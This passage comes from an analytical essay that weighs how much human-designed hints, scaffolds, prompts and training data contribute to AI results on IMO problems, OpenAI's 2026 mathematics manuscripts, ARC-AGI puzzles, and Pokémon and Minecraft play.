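Google said in its announcement that it had given Gemini access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and had added general hints and tips on approaching IMO problems to the model's instructions. These hints would be of little use outside mathematics contests, so the setup was not purely general-purpose. But human contestants also prepare with collected solutions and advice from coaches, and a tip that someone writes before seeing the problems could contain the key idea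 for one of them only by luck. The announcement gave neither the text of the hints nor a score without them, so it doesn't show how many of the 35 points depended on them.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, published their prompts. They took a model that anyone could use and reported that it had solved five of the same six problems inside this pipeline:

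1. The model writes several solutions, following a prompt that stresses rigour over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews each solution and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with a grader's instructions, goes through the solution line by line and lists errors and gaps.
4. It checks that list for false alarms.
5. It corrects the solution, which then goes back to the grader.
6. The scaffold accepts a solution that passes the grader five times in a row, and rejects one that keeps failing.

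Part of Huang and Yang's pipeline makes up for a limit on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could use at most 32,768 tokens for reasoning per call. They noticed that the first attempt almost always used them all. The review step gave the model another 32,768 to continue with. The grader's instructions describe what a rigorous proof looks like and apply to any problem.

In this first version of the paper, after seeing the problems, Huang and Yang also gave the model one-sentence hints for two of them. They suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry, which means working with coordinates, for Problem 2. They acknowledge that the hints helped, but argue that both methods are very general and that a larger system would have assigned an agent to try each of them anyway, which would mean the hints mainly saved computation.

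Problem 1 is a good test of that argument. In it, n straight lines must cover a triangular array of points with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the question is how many of the n lines can be sunny. Induction here means reducing the problem for n to the problem for n − 1, and the hint doesn't include a way to do this. One way is to count the 3n − 3 points on the edge of the triangle. A line that doesn't run along a side can cover at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is 4 or more, 2n is less than 3n − 3, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing this line leaves a smaller triangle and n − 1 lines, with the same number of sunny ones. Repeating the step reduces the problem to n = 3, which can be checked by hand.

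The model still had to find the main idea, the counting argument, or something equivalent. The hint is closer to "try small cases first" than to a solution, so Huang and Yang's defence is reasonable, but they chose the right method for each problem, whereas an unaided system would have had to try several and recognise which one had worked. The gold-medal claim in their title also depends on both of the problems with hints. Five solutions are worth 35 points, exactly enough for gold, while the three without hints are worth 21, which would have earned a bronze.

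Gemini did much worse without the pipeline. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, had it write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best, and the chosen solutions earned about 31% of the available points. That selection step is itself a simple scaffold, so the model alone would probably have scored lower. The gap between this baseline and five solved problems overstates what the pipeline added, because MathArena's runs had no hints. In a later version of their paper, Huang and Yang report that GPT-5 and Grok 4 also solved five problems in the pipeline, against baselines of 38.1% and 21.4%, so the gain was not limited to Gemini.

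As with the tournament in GenCluster, people decided that the model should criticise its own work and when it should stop, while the model wrote the criticism. A fixed loop like this can't make up for a model's inability to recognise a false proof. Huang and Yang say their grader seldom missed a critical error, but they didn't measure how often it did.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

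Unlike research problems, olympiad problems are guaranteed to have a solution that a good student could find within hours. Somebody must also decide which research problems are worth attempting. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results in many areas of mathematics. They include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

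According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI said it gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results that the company judged significant. It said the average result used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning but not the prompts, so outsiders cannot check whether a prompt contained a method, a promising lemma or only the question.

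Outside confirmation is partial. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. Lean can verify that a proof is valid for the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. A translator's mistake could similarly have made Problem 1 of IMO 2024 easy. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

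The unformalised results are less certain. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had gone out without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 more. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

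Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the error rate so soon after publication, since few people can have read most of the papers closely. Some are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out.

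Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of them, because the questions are so specialised or contradict what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work that BACON's designers did themselves when they chose which two columns of numbers to supply. The results would also be harder to compare with human work on famous open problems, since a system that picks its own questions can favour ones it is able to answer. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would show how selective the release was.

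The sharpest dispute over credit concerns OpenAI's announcement in September that the model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A Lean proof could show that the solution is correct, but not where the ideas came from.

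## What did human-written search and prompts add on the ARC puzzles?

Huang and Yang could suggest induction to their model because it is a standard method for olympiad problems. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, to make such preparation useless. Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, and finding it takes only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting, and inside and outside. Developers have nevertheless prepared systems for ARC with hand-written operations, prompts and practice puzzles. Several have published scores for the same model with and without a scaffold.

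### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. One rule turns every input into its output. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. The puzzle files store the ten colours as the digits 0 to 9. In this invented example, 0 is an empty cell.

```
            Input     Output
Example 1   3 0 0     3 0 0
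            0 0 0     3 0 0
            0 0 0     3 0 0

Example 2   0 0 0     0 0 0
            0 6 0     0 6 0
            0 0 0     0 6 0

Test        0 0 0     ?
            0 0 4
            0 0 0
```

Example 1 fits both "fill the whole column" and "extend the coloured cell down to the bottom edge". Example 2 rules out filling the whole column, so the answer has a 4 in the middle and bottom cells of the right-hand column.

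People need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025. Official scores come from two hidden sets. The foundation keeps the private set away from outside companies, but it sends the semi-private set to commercial models over the internet, so those puzzles could leak. Developers also have a public set with answers, but scores on it are less reliable.

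### Search over hand-written operations

The first ARC contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The winner, who used the name icecuber, wrote a library of operations on grids and a program that tried combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. This program solved about 20% of the private puzzles. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024).

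A library of 100 operations allows 100 million sequences of four, which a fast program can search, but each further step multiplies the number by 100. If the library contains "extend downwards", the example above takes one step. Otherwise the search has to build that operation from smaller ones and may never find it. The library's author decided which rules would be easy to find, much as LISP made some mathematical ideas easy for AM to find. But the author had not seen the hidden puzzles, and the program found the right combination for each one by trial and error.

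Other teams wrote different libraries, which solved different puzzles. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, counting any puzzle that at least one entry solved. All of these entries used some form of brute-force search. No single system scored 49%, and one that combined the entries would have had to choose among their answers. Chollet and colleagues still took the figure as a sign that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 did little to measure general intelligence, and they designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist this kind of search.

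### Programs written by language models

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, replaced the library with GPT-4o, which could write any rule as a Python program. His system worked through four steps for each puzzle:

1. A long hand-written prompt presented the examples and asked for a program.
2. GPT-4o wrote thousands of programs. ARC Prize gives the number as 2,048.
3. A script ran each program on the examples.
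4. GPT-4o revised the most promising failures, and the scaffold chose programs by how well they reproduced the examples.

The system scored 43% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, while GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly for the output grid. The direct test allowed one attempt instead of two and did not let the model write a program, so the prompts and the search do not account for the whole 38-point difference.

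Chollet and colleagues say the method needs a lot of prompt engineering to work well. But the prompts could not state the rule of a hidden puzzle. GPT-4o had to write a correct program at least once, and the examples helped identify it. AlphaCode had used much the same method on programming problems two years earlier, so the core of Greenblatt's system was not specific to ARC, even if his prompts were.

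Extensive search made up for a weakness in the model. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a system like Greenblatt's could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle. They also noted that brute-force search over hand-written operations scored in the same 40% range with comparable amounts of computing, so GPT-4o's knowledge of programming was about as useful on these puzzles as a good library of such operations.

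Jeremy Berman followed Greenblatt's example with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 53.6%, compared with 14% for the model alone in a single attempt. In his account, *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he wondered whether the leading models were already intelligent enough to solve ARC and only needed enough prodding. His result partly supports this. Sonnet could sometimes write a correct program, but it needed many attempts and an outside check to identify it.

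### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes the model's parameters for each hidden puzzle before the model answers. A puzzle with three examples can become three practice puzzles, each using two of the examples as examples and the third as the test. Developers then make more of these by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping the colours. Turning every grid in the invented example a quarter turn clockwise changes "extend downwards" to "extend to the left", which gives a new puzzle with a consistent rule and known answers.

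The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1, also used such transformations to choose their answers. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) explain in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that the trained model generated candidate grids, and the system ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each one across several rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle.

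People chose the transformations, which rely on the fact that a rotated or recoloured ARC puzzle is usually as good as the original. This is not true of most tasks. An English sentence, for example, makes no sense in mirror writing. Even on ARC, it holds only if every grid in the puzzle is changed in the same way. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), independent researcher Johan Land explains that he considered giving his models' programs rotated pairs as extra tests but rejected the idea. In the invented example, a correct program would fail such a test because the colour would have to run sideways.

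The training seems to have mattered a great deal. No system that predicted the output grid directly scored above 11% without it. But different teams built those systems, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the training's effect.

In the 2025 contest, developers did more of the work before the test. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won with 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. They combined the ARChitects' approach with synthetic puzzles, which they made by mixing concepts from existing ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, gives the number of puzzles as 103,000 in one place and 266,000 in another. After transformations, the team had 3.26 million training samples for a model of only four billion parameters. The team could not know the rules of the hidden puzzles, but this training made it likely that the model had practised on something similar. The system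 cost about $0.20 per puzzle to run.

More synthetic puzzles do not always help. Nguyen and Trinh further trained NVARC's released model on 1,920 real ARC puzzles, which raised its average on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also built 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, which a program had assembled in a purpose-built language, and found no improvement from them. These puzzles differed from real ones in some obvious ways. For instance, the output grid had the same dimensions as the input in 10% of pairs, against 70% in the public evaluation set. The experiment doesn't show that NVARC's own synthetic puzzles were useless, because the model had already learned from those.

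### Refinement pipelines on ARC-AGI-2

By late 2025, commercial reasoning models were good enough for outside developers to build loops around them that propose a rule, test it on the examples and revise it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls these refinement loops. Berman's new system evolved rules written in English. Another developer, Pang, built a system that evolved Python programs and built up its own library of reusable pieces, whereas in 2020 people had written such pieces by hand. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that two Gemini 3 models already far outperformed both systems on ARC-AGI-2.

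The table compares three other pipelines with their underlying models and gives costs per puzzle where available. The scores for Land's system and for one by the company Poetiq are from the semi-private set. Imbue, another AI company, measured its own scores on the public set (*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution*, 2026).

| Pipeline | Underlying model | Model alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
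| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% ($0.81) | 54% ($31) |
| Land | Mainly GPT-5.2 | 52.9% ($1.90) | 72.9% ($38.99) |
| Imbue | Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% ($2.67) |
| Imbue | Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% ($2.42) |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% ($8.71) |

Poetiq's pipeline added 23 points and made each puzzle about 38 times as expensive. It was still cheaper and more accurate than Google's heavy-reasoning version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, and later 75% on the public set with GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 result involved changes to the prompt and the code, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), so it did not test an unchanged scaffold.

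Land's system had the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced its result on 3 February 2026. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 candidate answers. Some runs receive the grids as text and some as a picture, and others write programs. The scaffold stops early if the first candidates agree.
2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the candidates with their reasoning and names the two likeliest answers. A judge may also combine parts of several candidates into a new answer.
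3. The scaffold gives two points to each judge's first choice and one to the second, then submits the two answers with the most points.

GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging, so its score without the pipeline is the fairest baseline. The pipeline added 20 points at about 20 times the price. Some of that cost was wasted because many calls to OpenAI's service failed. On the public set, the system scored 76.1% and cost $19.69 per puzzle.

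In Land's results for the public set, the system got 128 of 167 test grids right. Submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120. The judges' choices added seven and their combined answers added one, so the most original part of the design accounted for eight of the 128. Most of the improvement over a single run of GPT-5.2 probably came from generating varied candidates and counting votes. Land did not rerun the system with parts removed, because each full run cost about $2,400. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of the model, scored only 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle.

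On one of the puzzles that voting would have missed, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, compared the answers using a procedure Land had supplied. It found that the candidates disagreed only about what happens at the edge of the grid, and used the two attempts to cover both possibilities.

Land also tried putting more human strategy into the prompts, such as telling the models to identify objects before describing the transformation, or to look for symmetry, rotation and colour changes. The more guidance he gave, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles, though he observed this during development and not in a controlled experiment. He thinks that following instructions uses up some of the model's reasoning and makes the candidates too similar.

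The final system still contains some knowledge of ARC. Land compared nine ways of writing a grid as text and found that poor choices reduced performance by about 10%. In his prompt for the judges, he also warned that "new mechanics are introduced in the test example", which describes how ARC's designers make their puzzles.

Imbue built a similar observation into its scoring. Its system starts from a program that returns the input unchanged, has the model write altered versions, and keeps the better ones to alter in the next round. How well a program reproduces the examples makes up 90% of its score. Another 7% is a model's estimate of whether the program will also work on the test inputs, and 3% rewards simplicity. Imbue added the last two parts because a program can pass every example and still be wrong. In one puzzle, all the examples have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left,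 but one test grid has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red lines fails on that grid. Imbue's designers had recognised that this kind of mistake is common, but the model still had to find the rule.

Imbue used the same framework and prompts with all three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, gained the fewest points, but it also had the fewest puzzles left to solve. The pipeline solved about 25% of the puzzles that Kimi K2.5 had failed to solve alone, compared with 42% for Gemini 3 Flash and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results therefore do not show that a good pipeline loses its value as models improve, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain amounts to only about eight puzzles.

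There is little evidence that these methods work outside ARC. Chollet and colleagues described the refinement harnesses they had seen by the end of 2025 as domain-specific. Imbue's evolution tool is a partial exception, since Imbue first built it to improve the prompts of Vet, a program that checks the work of coding agents. But the scoring rules described above are specific to ARC, and Imbue gives no figures for how much the tool improved Vet.

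Land says his paper contains no evidence of transfer to other domains. His system did score 94.5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, which he calls a fully blind test because he had not used ARC-AGI-1 puzzles during design. But he had worked with the ARC-AGI-2 training set, which includes puzzles taken from ARC-AGI-1, according to Chollet and colleagues. Calling the test fully blind is therefore an overstatement, because he already knew this type of puzzle even though the hidden ones were new to him.

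Land's lead ended later in February, when a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle, about a third of his cost. Land had expected stronger models to narrow the gap, but Deep Think may contain a scaffold of its own. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while the earlier version of Deep Think used 138,000. Chollet and colleagues expected AI companies to move general refinement methods behind their own interfaces. Outsiders cannot tell how much of a procedure like Land's is running behind such an interface.

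### ARC puzzles in the models' training

People may also have prepared the models themselves for ARC. Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code even though the code wasn't in its prompt. The digits in the grids could have stood for any colours, or for something else, so the model had almost certainly learned the code from ARC material.

This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC data, but we can infer little from it about the effect on the score. The color code has been public since 2019, so a model could learn it from ordinary web pages. Knowing that 3 means green also does not reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe the exposure helped, but they could not measure how much or tell whether it was deliberate.

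Training on checked solutions to millions of generated puzzles would help a model more than knowing the colour code, because few hidden puzzles would then differ much from ones it had practised. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that the leading models have trained this way, but the colour code is the only specific evidence it gives.

Nguyen and Trinh tried something similar on a very small scale. They trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 1,036 of its own correct solutions and ran it under the contest's limits of four modest GPUs and 12 hours. Their scaffold cut off overlong reasoning and made a long first attempt at every test input before starting any second attempts. After each answer, it also had the model write a program, and a script checked that program against the examples. The score on the semi-private set rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, and most of the gain came from the scaffold.

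The same model had scored 42.36% without the extra training when ARC Prize tested it with no time limit. The scaffold therefore mostly recovered points the model had lost to the contest's limits. The experiment cannot show what training on millions of solutions would do, and Qwen's developers may already have trained it on ARC puzzles.

Deep Think's 84.6% may therefore reflect human preparation for the benchmark, as Land's 72.9% does. Land published his code and prompts, so anyone can look for human problem-solving in them, but outsiders cannot inspect Google's training data. If Google did train on ARC-like puzzles, its engineers targeted the benchmark much as icecuber did with a library of operations. The resulting skill would belong to the model, but it might not extend far beyond coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation now argues that hidden test puzzles must differ in kind from the public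 ones, and its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grid puzzles with interactive games.

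## How much help do models get when they play Pokémon and Minecraft?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, but fans have described nearly every room of Pokémon Red and Blue (1996) online. The player walks through towns and caves, catches creatures, wins eight badges from gym leaders, and then defeats the Elite Four and the Champion. A person needs about 25 hours to finish. Few of the decisions are difficult, but a model has to make tens of thousands, and only the recent ones fit in its prompt.

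In early 2025, Anthropic employee David Hershey began streaming Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, responded with Gemini Plays Pokémon, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May. Claude did not finish Red until May 2026. This one-year gap is poor evidence of how the models compare, because their harnesses gave them different help.

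### Leaving a building in two harnesses

In *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, Hershey told Engadget that he spent "some ungodly number of hours" tinkering before an earlier version of Claude could leave the player's home and find Professor Oak.

```
P . # . E
. . # . .
. . . . .
```

A player who heads straight for the exit hits the wall after one step. Breadth-first search, a standard method, finds a way round by marking every square one step from the player, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit.

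```
P 1 # 7 8
1 2 # 6 7
2 3 4 5 6
```

A player with this grid can easily find the shortest route by following the numbers back from 8. A player who has only the pixels must first tell floor from wall, and in a larger room must also remember the parts that have scrolled off the screen. A harness can therefore help with seeing, remembering and deciding where to go. The two 2025 harnesses divided the work as follows.

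| Part of the decision | Claude Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the room | Screenshot with walkable squares marked, plus facts read from the game's memory | Screenshot with a grid, plus text from the game's memory, including which squares are walkable |
| Remembering it | Notes that Claude writes | A text map of everywhere Gemini has been, which the harness keeps up to date |
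| Finding a route | A program walks to any reachable square on the screen that Claude picks | Gemini plans the route itself or calls a second Gemini with a route-finding prompt |
| Choosing a destination | Claude, with a second Claude as critic | Gemini, with another Gemini commenting every 25 turns |

If the whole room fits on the screen, Claude only has to name the exit's square, and ordinary code finds a path around any walls. Gemini has to work out the route by reasoning, but it has an exact map, and its prompt suggests methods such as breadth-first search. Zhang's harness for Gemini therefore helps more with seeing and remembering than Hershey's harness for Claude, but less with finding routes.

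A tool helps only if the model uses it. *Research Notes* describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in Hershey's basic scaffold, and reports that Claude almost never used the navigation tool when it first became available.

### The first and second Gemini runs

Zhang built much of his harness while Gemini was playing. He added the route-finding agent after Gemini got lost in a maze in the Rocket Hideout. For the caves of Victory Road, where the player pushes boulders onto switches, he added a "Boulder Puzzle Strategist", another copy of Gemini prompted to work through sequences of pushes. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his description of the project, Zhang says his interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and that he gave only one specific hint, which was to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. Viewers also saw him tell Gemini to stay on one floor of the hideout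 and solve the maze there, but Gemini did not follow the instruction.

The first run took more than 800 hours. For the second, Zhang wiped Gemini's memory, started a new game and promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini stuck with no way forward. Gemini finished in 406 hours. Zhang calls this run "fully autonomous", which is accurate if it means that nobody helped during play. But the second run kept the tools from the first, so Gemini started with human-built solutions to obstacles that had stopped it before. Zhang also planned to improve the harness and start over if Gemini got permanently stuck, so a successful run could come after any number of failed runs and fixes to the harness.

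The drop from over 800 hours to 406 doesn't measure what the tools added either, because Zhang had also moved to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and luck makes a large difference in a single game.

Zhang also answers the complaint that the text map is cheating. "Humans naturally build mental maps while playing games," he writes, and models could not yet do so. The map showed only places Gemini had already visited, so it did not reveal the way ahead. This is a reasonable defence of the help with remembering, since a person who draws a map on paper while playing is not cheating.

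But the argument doesn't cover everything the map contained. A person drawing a map has to judge from the picture whether a dark patch is a wall or a doorway, and may get it wrong. Zhang's harness took this information from the game's memory, where it is always right. According to *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), Google's own report on Gemini found that the agent played about as well without the screenshots, so the map and the other text had replaced the model's vision as well as its memory.

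A later Gemini model finished Pokémon Blue around March 2026 without the map, the walkability data or the ready-made prompts for routes and boulders, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, an essay by a long-time follower of the streams. It could still write its own Python scripts for route-finding. This supports Zhang's claim that he was compensating for a temporary weakness, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's victory still isn't evidence that the older model could navigate by sight.

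### Different models in the same harness

*Orak* (2025), a benchmark that covers several video games, tested different models with the same Pokémon Red harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, DeepSeek-R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9, while six small open models scored zero. Adding modules to the harness made much less difference than changing the model. GPT-4o scored 33.3 with no modules and 38.9 with separate steps for reflecting and planning. But every version of the harness gave the model the state of the game as text, so these scores don't measure how much that text contributed.

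The most thorough attempt to separate the model's contribution from the harness's is a contest in which agents play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym badge. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, complain that earlier runs used different games, harnesses and measures of progress, so nobody could say whether a success came from the model, the harness or hard-coded assumptions about what was on the screen. Their own harness includes a conventional route-finding program and separate agents for battles, gym puzzles, reflection and checking whether an objective is complete. The description of a related code release, reproduced in Gitpedia's *Continual harness*, also lists a damage calculator, a chart of which creature types beat which, and "curated objectives". A model given such objectives doesn't have to work out where to go next, which is a large part of playing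 the game.

These are the times to the first badge.

| Player | Hours and minutes |
|---|---|
| Fastest human in the study | 0:18 |
| Winning contest entry | 0:40 |
| Average human | 1:22 |
| Fastest entry in which a language model played throughout | 1:29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness (average) | 2:24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness (range) | 6:25 to 20:45 |

With the same harness, the time taken varied several-fold depending on the model. Part of the difference came from reply speed, because the game keeps running while the model generates a response. Gemini 3 Flash was faster than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions. In the winning entry, a language model divided the route into subgoals and wrote a script for each. Small neural networks then learned to imitate the scripts and improved through reinforcement learning, so no language model had to reason about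 each step.

Without a harness, the models completed effectively none of the route, which is unsurprising because a model that retains nothing between screens could hardly finish a game. The results with the general-purpose coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are more informative. In these harnesses, models from the same companies lost track of their progress and made false assumptions about what they had already done. Karten and colleagues attribute this to a lack of robust long-term memory and sufficiently detailed plans.

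The smuggled-intelligence objection can therefore apply even to a task with no single hard step. Keeping track of progress may be the hardest part, and designers take that over when they build a harness that stores the plan, checks off each objective and supplies the next one.

A Princeton senior thesis, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), compares successive versions of a human-designed expert harness to find which design decisions mattered most. The finished version combined memory, planning, stored skills, subagents and self-reflection. This comparison is weaker evidence than removing one part at a time, because later versions also contain the earlier improvements. The thesis also compares five harness configurations in 24-hour runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Harnesses the model built for itself were at least as efficient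 as the expert harness through about 80% of the benchmark, so the human-designed parts were replaceable over that stretch.

By October 2026, the leading models differed mainly in how efficiently they reached the first badge. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned the first badge in Pokémon Blue after 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while Kimi K3 stalled soon after the start. The human record was about 40,435 frames.

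### Choosing from a list

Jev may have contributed less to finishing Pokémon Red than any other model that has finished it. It is a decision model that neither reads the screen nor writes text. It receives a list of options with some facts about each and picks one. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that it entered the game's Hall of Fame on 23 September 2026. The log of changes to its harness had 474 entries, most of which described a failure and its fix. Claude Opus 5 watched the game and rewrote the options when Jev got stuck, and the list of options also included tips from human viewers.

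Another developer, Christian Mathiesen, first let Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left the opening town. His later version read the game's memory and listed the legal options, so Jev didn't have to find the goal or the ways to reach it. Jev still had to choose well, but its victory is at least as much evidence about the people and the Claude model that wrote the options as about Jev.

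### Fewer aids and memorised walkthroughs

Hershey also changed his harness over the year, removing some forms of help and adding others. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that earlier updates had removed the critic, some visual hints and general advice from the prompt. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots. He also allowed more button presses per turn, so the number of turns is not comparable with earlier runs.

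The previous model, Opus 4.6, had reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. The essay attributes this to poor vision, because the model could not find the switches where the boulders belong. Opus 4.7 saw them even without the new zoom tool. Another viewer replied that Opus 4.6 had often noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration. If so, the model saw the switch but failed to reason about it. A label reading "switch" would have helped with either problem, so help with seeing is not always clearly separate from help with deciding.

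In June 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model worked from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. This setup lacks most of the help in the table above, including the marked squares and the program that walked round walls.

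Anthropic lists what it removed from the harness but doesn't describe the rest. The harness must at least have captured screenshots and passed on button presses. It almost certainly also carried information forward, since a whole playthrough would not fit in one prompt. Anthropic doesn't report the number of steps, the number of attempts, or the cost. It also doesn't publish the instructions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prompt contained advice about the game.

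An independent blogger built a replacement harness, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with a summary written by the model. The prompt contained no routes or battle advice, but it did include procedural tips based on earlier failures, such as pressing Start to skip the looping introduction and treating old notes as guesses.

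Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The run is good evidence that the model could see well enough to get through the opening with very little help. It does not establish the blogger's conclusion that finishing the game would depend on budget rather than capability, because the places where earlier Claudes got stuck for weeks or months, such as Silph Co. and Victory Road, come much later.

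In the same logs, the model also got help from its memory of Pokémon games, even though its prompt included an instruction not to rely on it. It wrote down the "Oak's Parcel" errand, including which city to visit and whom to talk to, 141 turns before it received the item. It also knew in advance which creature its rival would choose. Similarly, in the first Gemini run, Gemini got past one city because it remembered that the eastern exit is blocked by a tree the player can cut down.

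The models had learned about the game from walkthroughs that people wrote, so they had human help with deciding where to go even when the harness gave none. Like a child with a guidebook, they still had to get there themselves, but because of that help, a victory in FireRed is weaker evidence of how a model would explore a game that nobody had described.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tests this with little-known fan-made games, such as Pokémon Brown. Its agents failed at simple early tasks but played considerably better with hand-built perception aids. The paper credits earlier Pokémon victories to harnesses and concludes that even frontier models cannot play such games without human-made scaffolds. That conclusion is too broad if Anthropic's account of FireRed is right. The two results could both be right if familiarity with the official games makes up for weak perception. But fan games have both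 unfamiliar maps and unfamiliar graphics, so the agents' failures don't show which one caused them.

### Voyager's interface to Minecraft

Minecraft generates a new landscape for each world, so a model has no fixed route to memorise. Players dig up materials and turn them into tools, which let them dig up better materials. But the sequence from wood to diamond is the same in every world and is well documented online.

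Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced Voyager, the best-known language-model agent for the game, in 2023. GPT-4 played without seeing any images. The scaffold described the surroundings in text, including nearby blocks and creatures, the player's health and the contents of the inventory, and GPT-4 replied with a short program. Voyager worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposed the next task, following a prompt that asked it to discover as many different things as possible without attempting anything too hard.
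2. It wrote a program for the task, using functions that people had supplied.
3. The scaffold ran the program and returned any errors and changes in the game, so that GPT-4 could revise its code.
4. Another call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete.
5. Successful programs went into a library, from which later prompts retrieved the most relevant ones.

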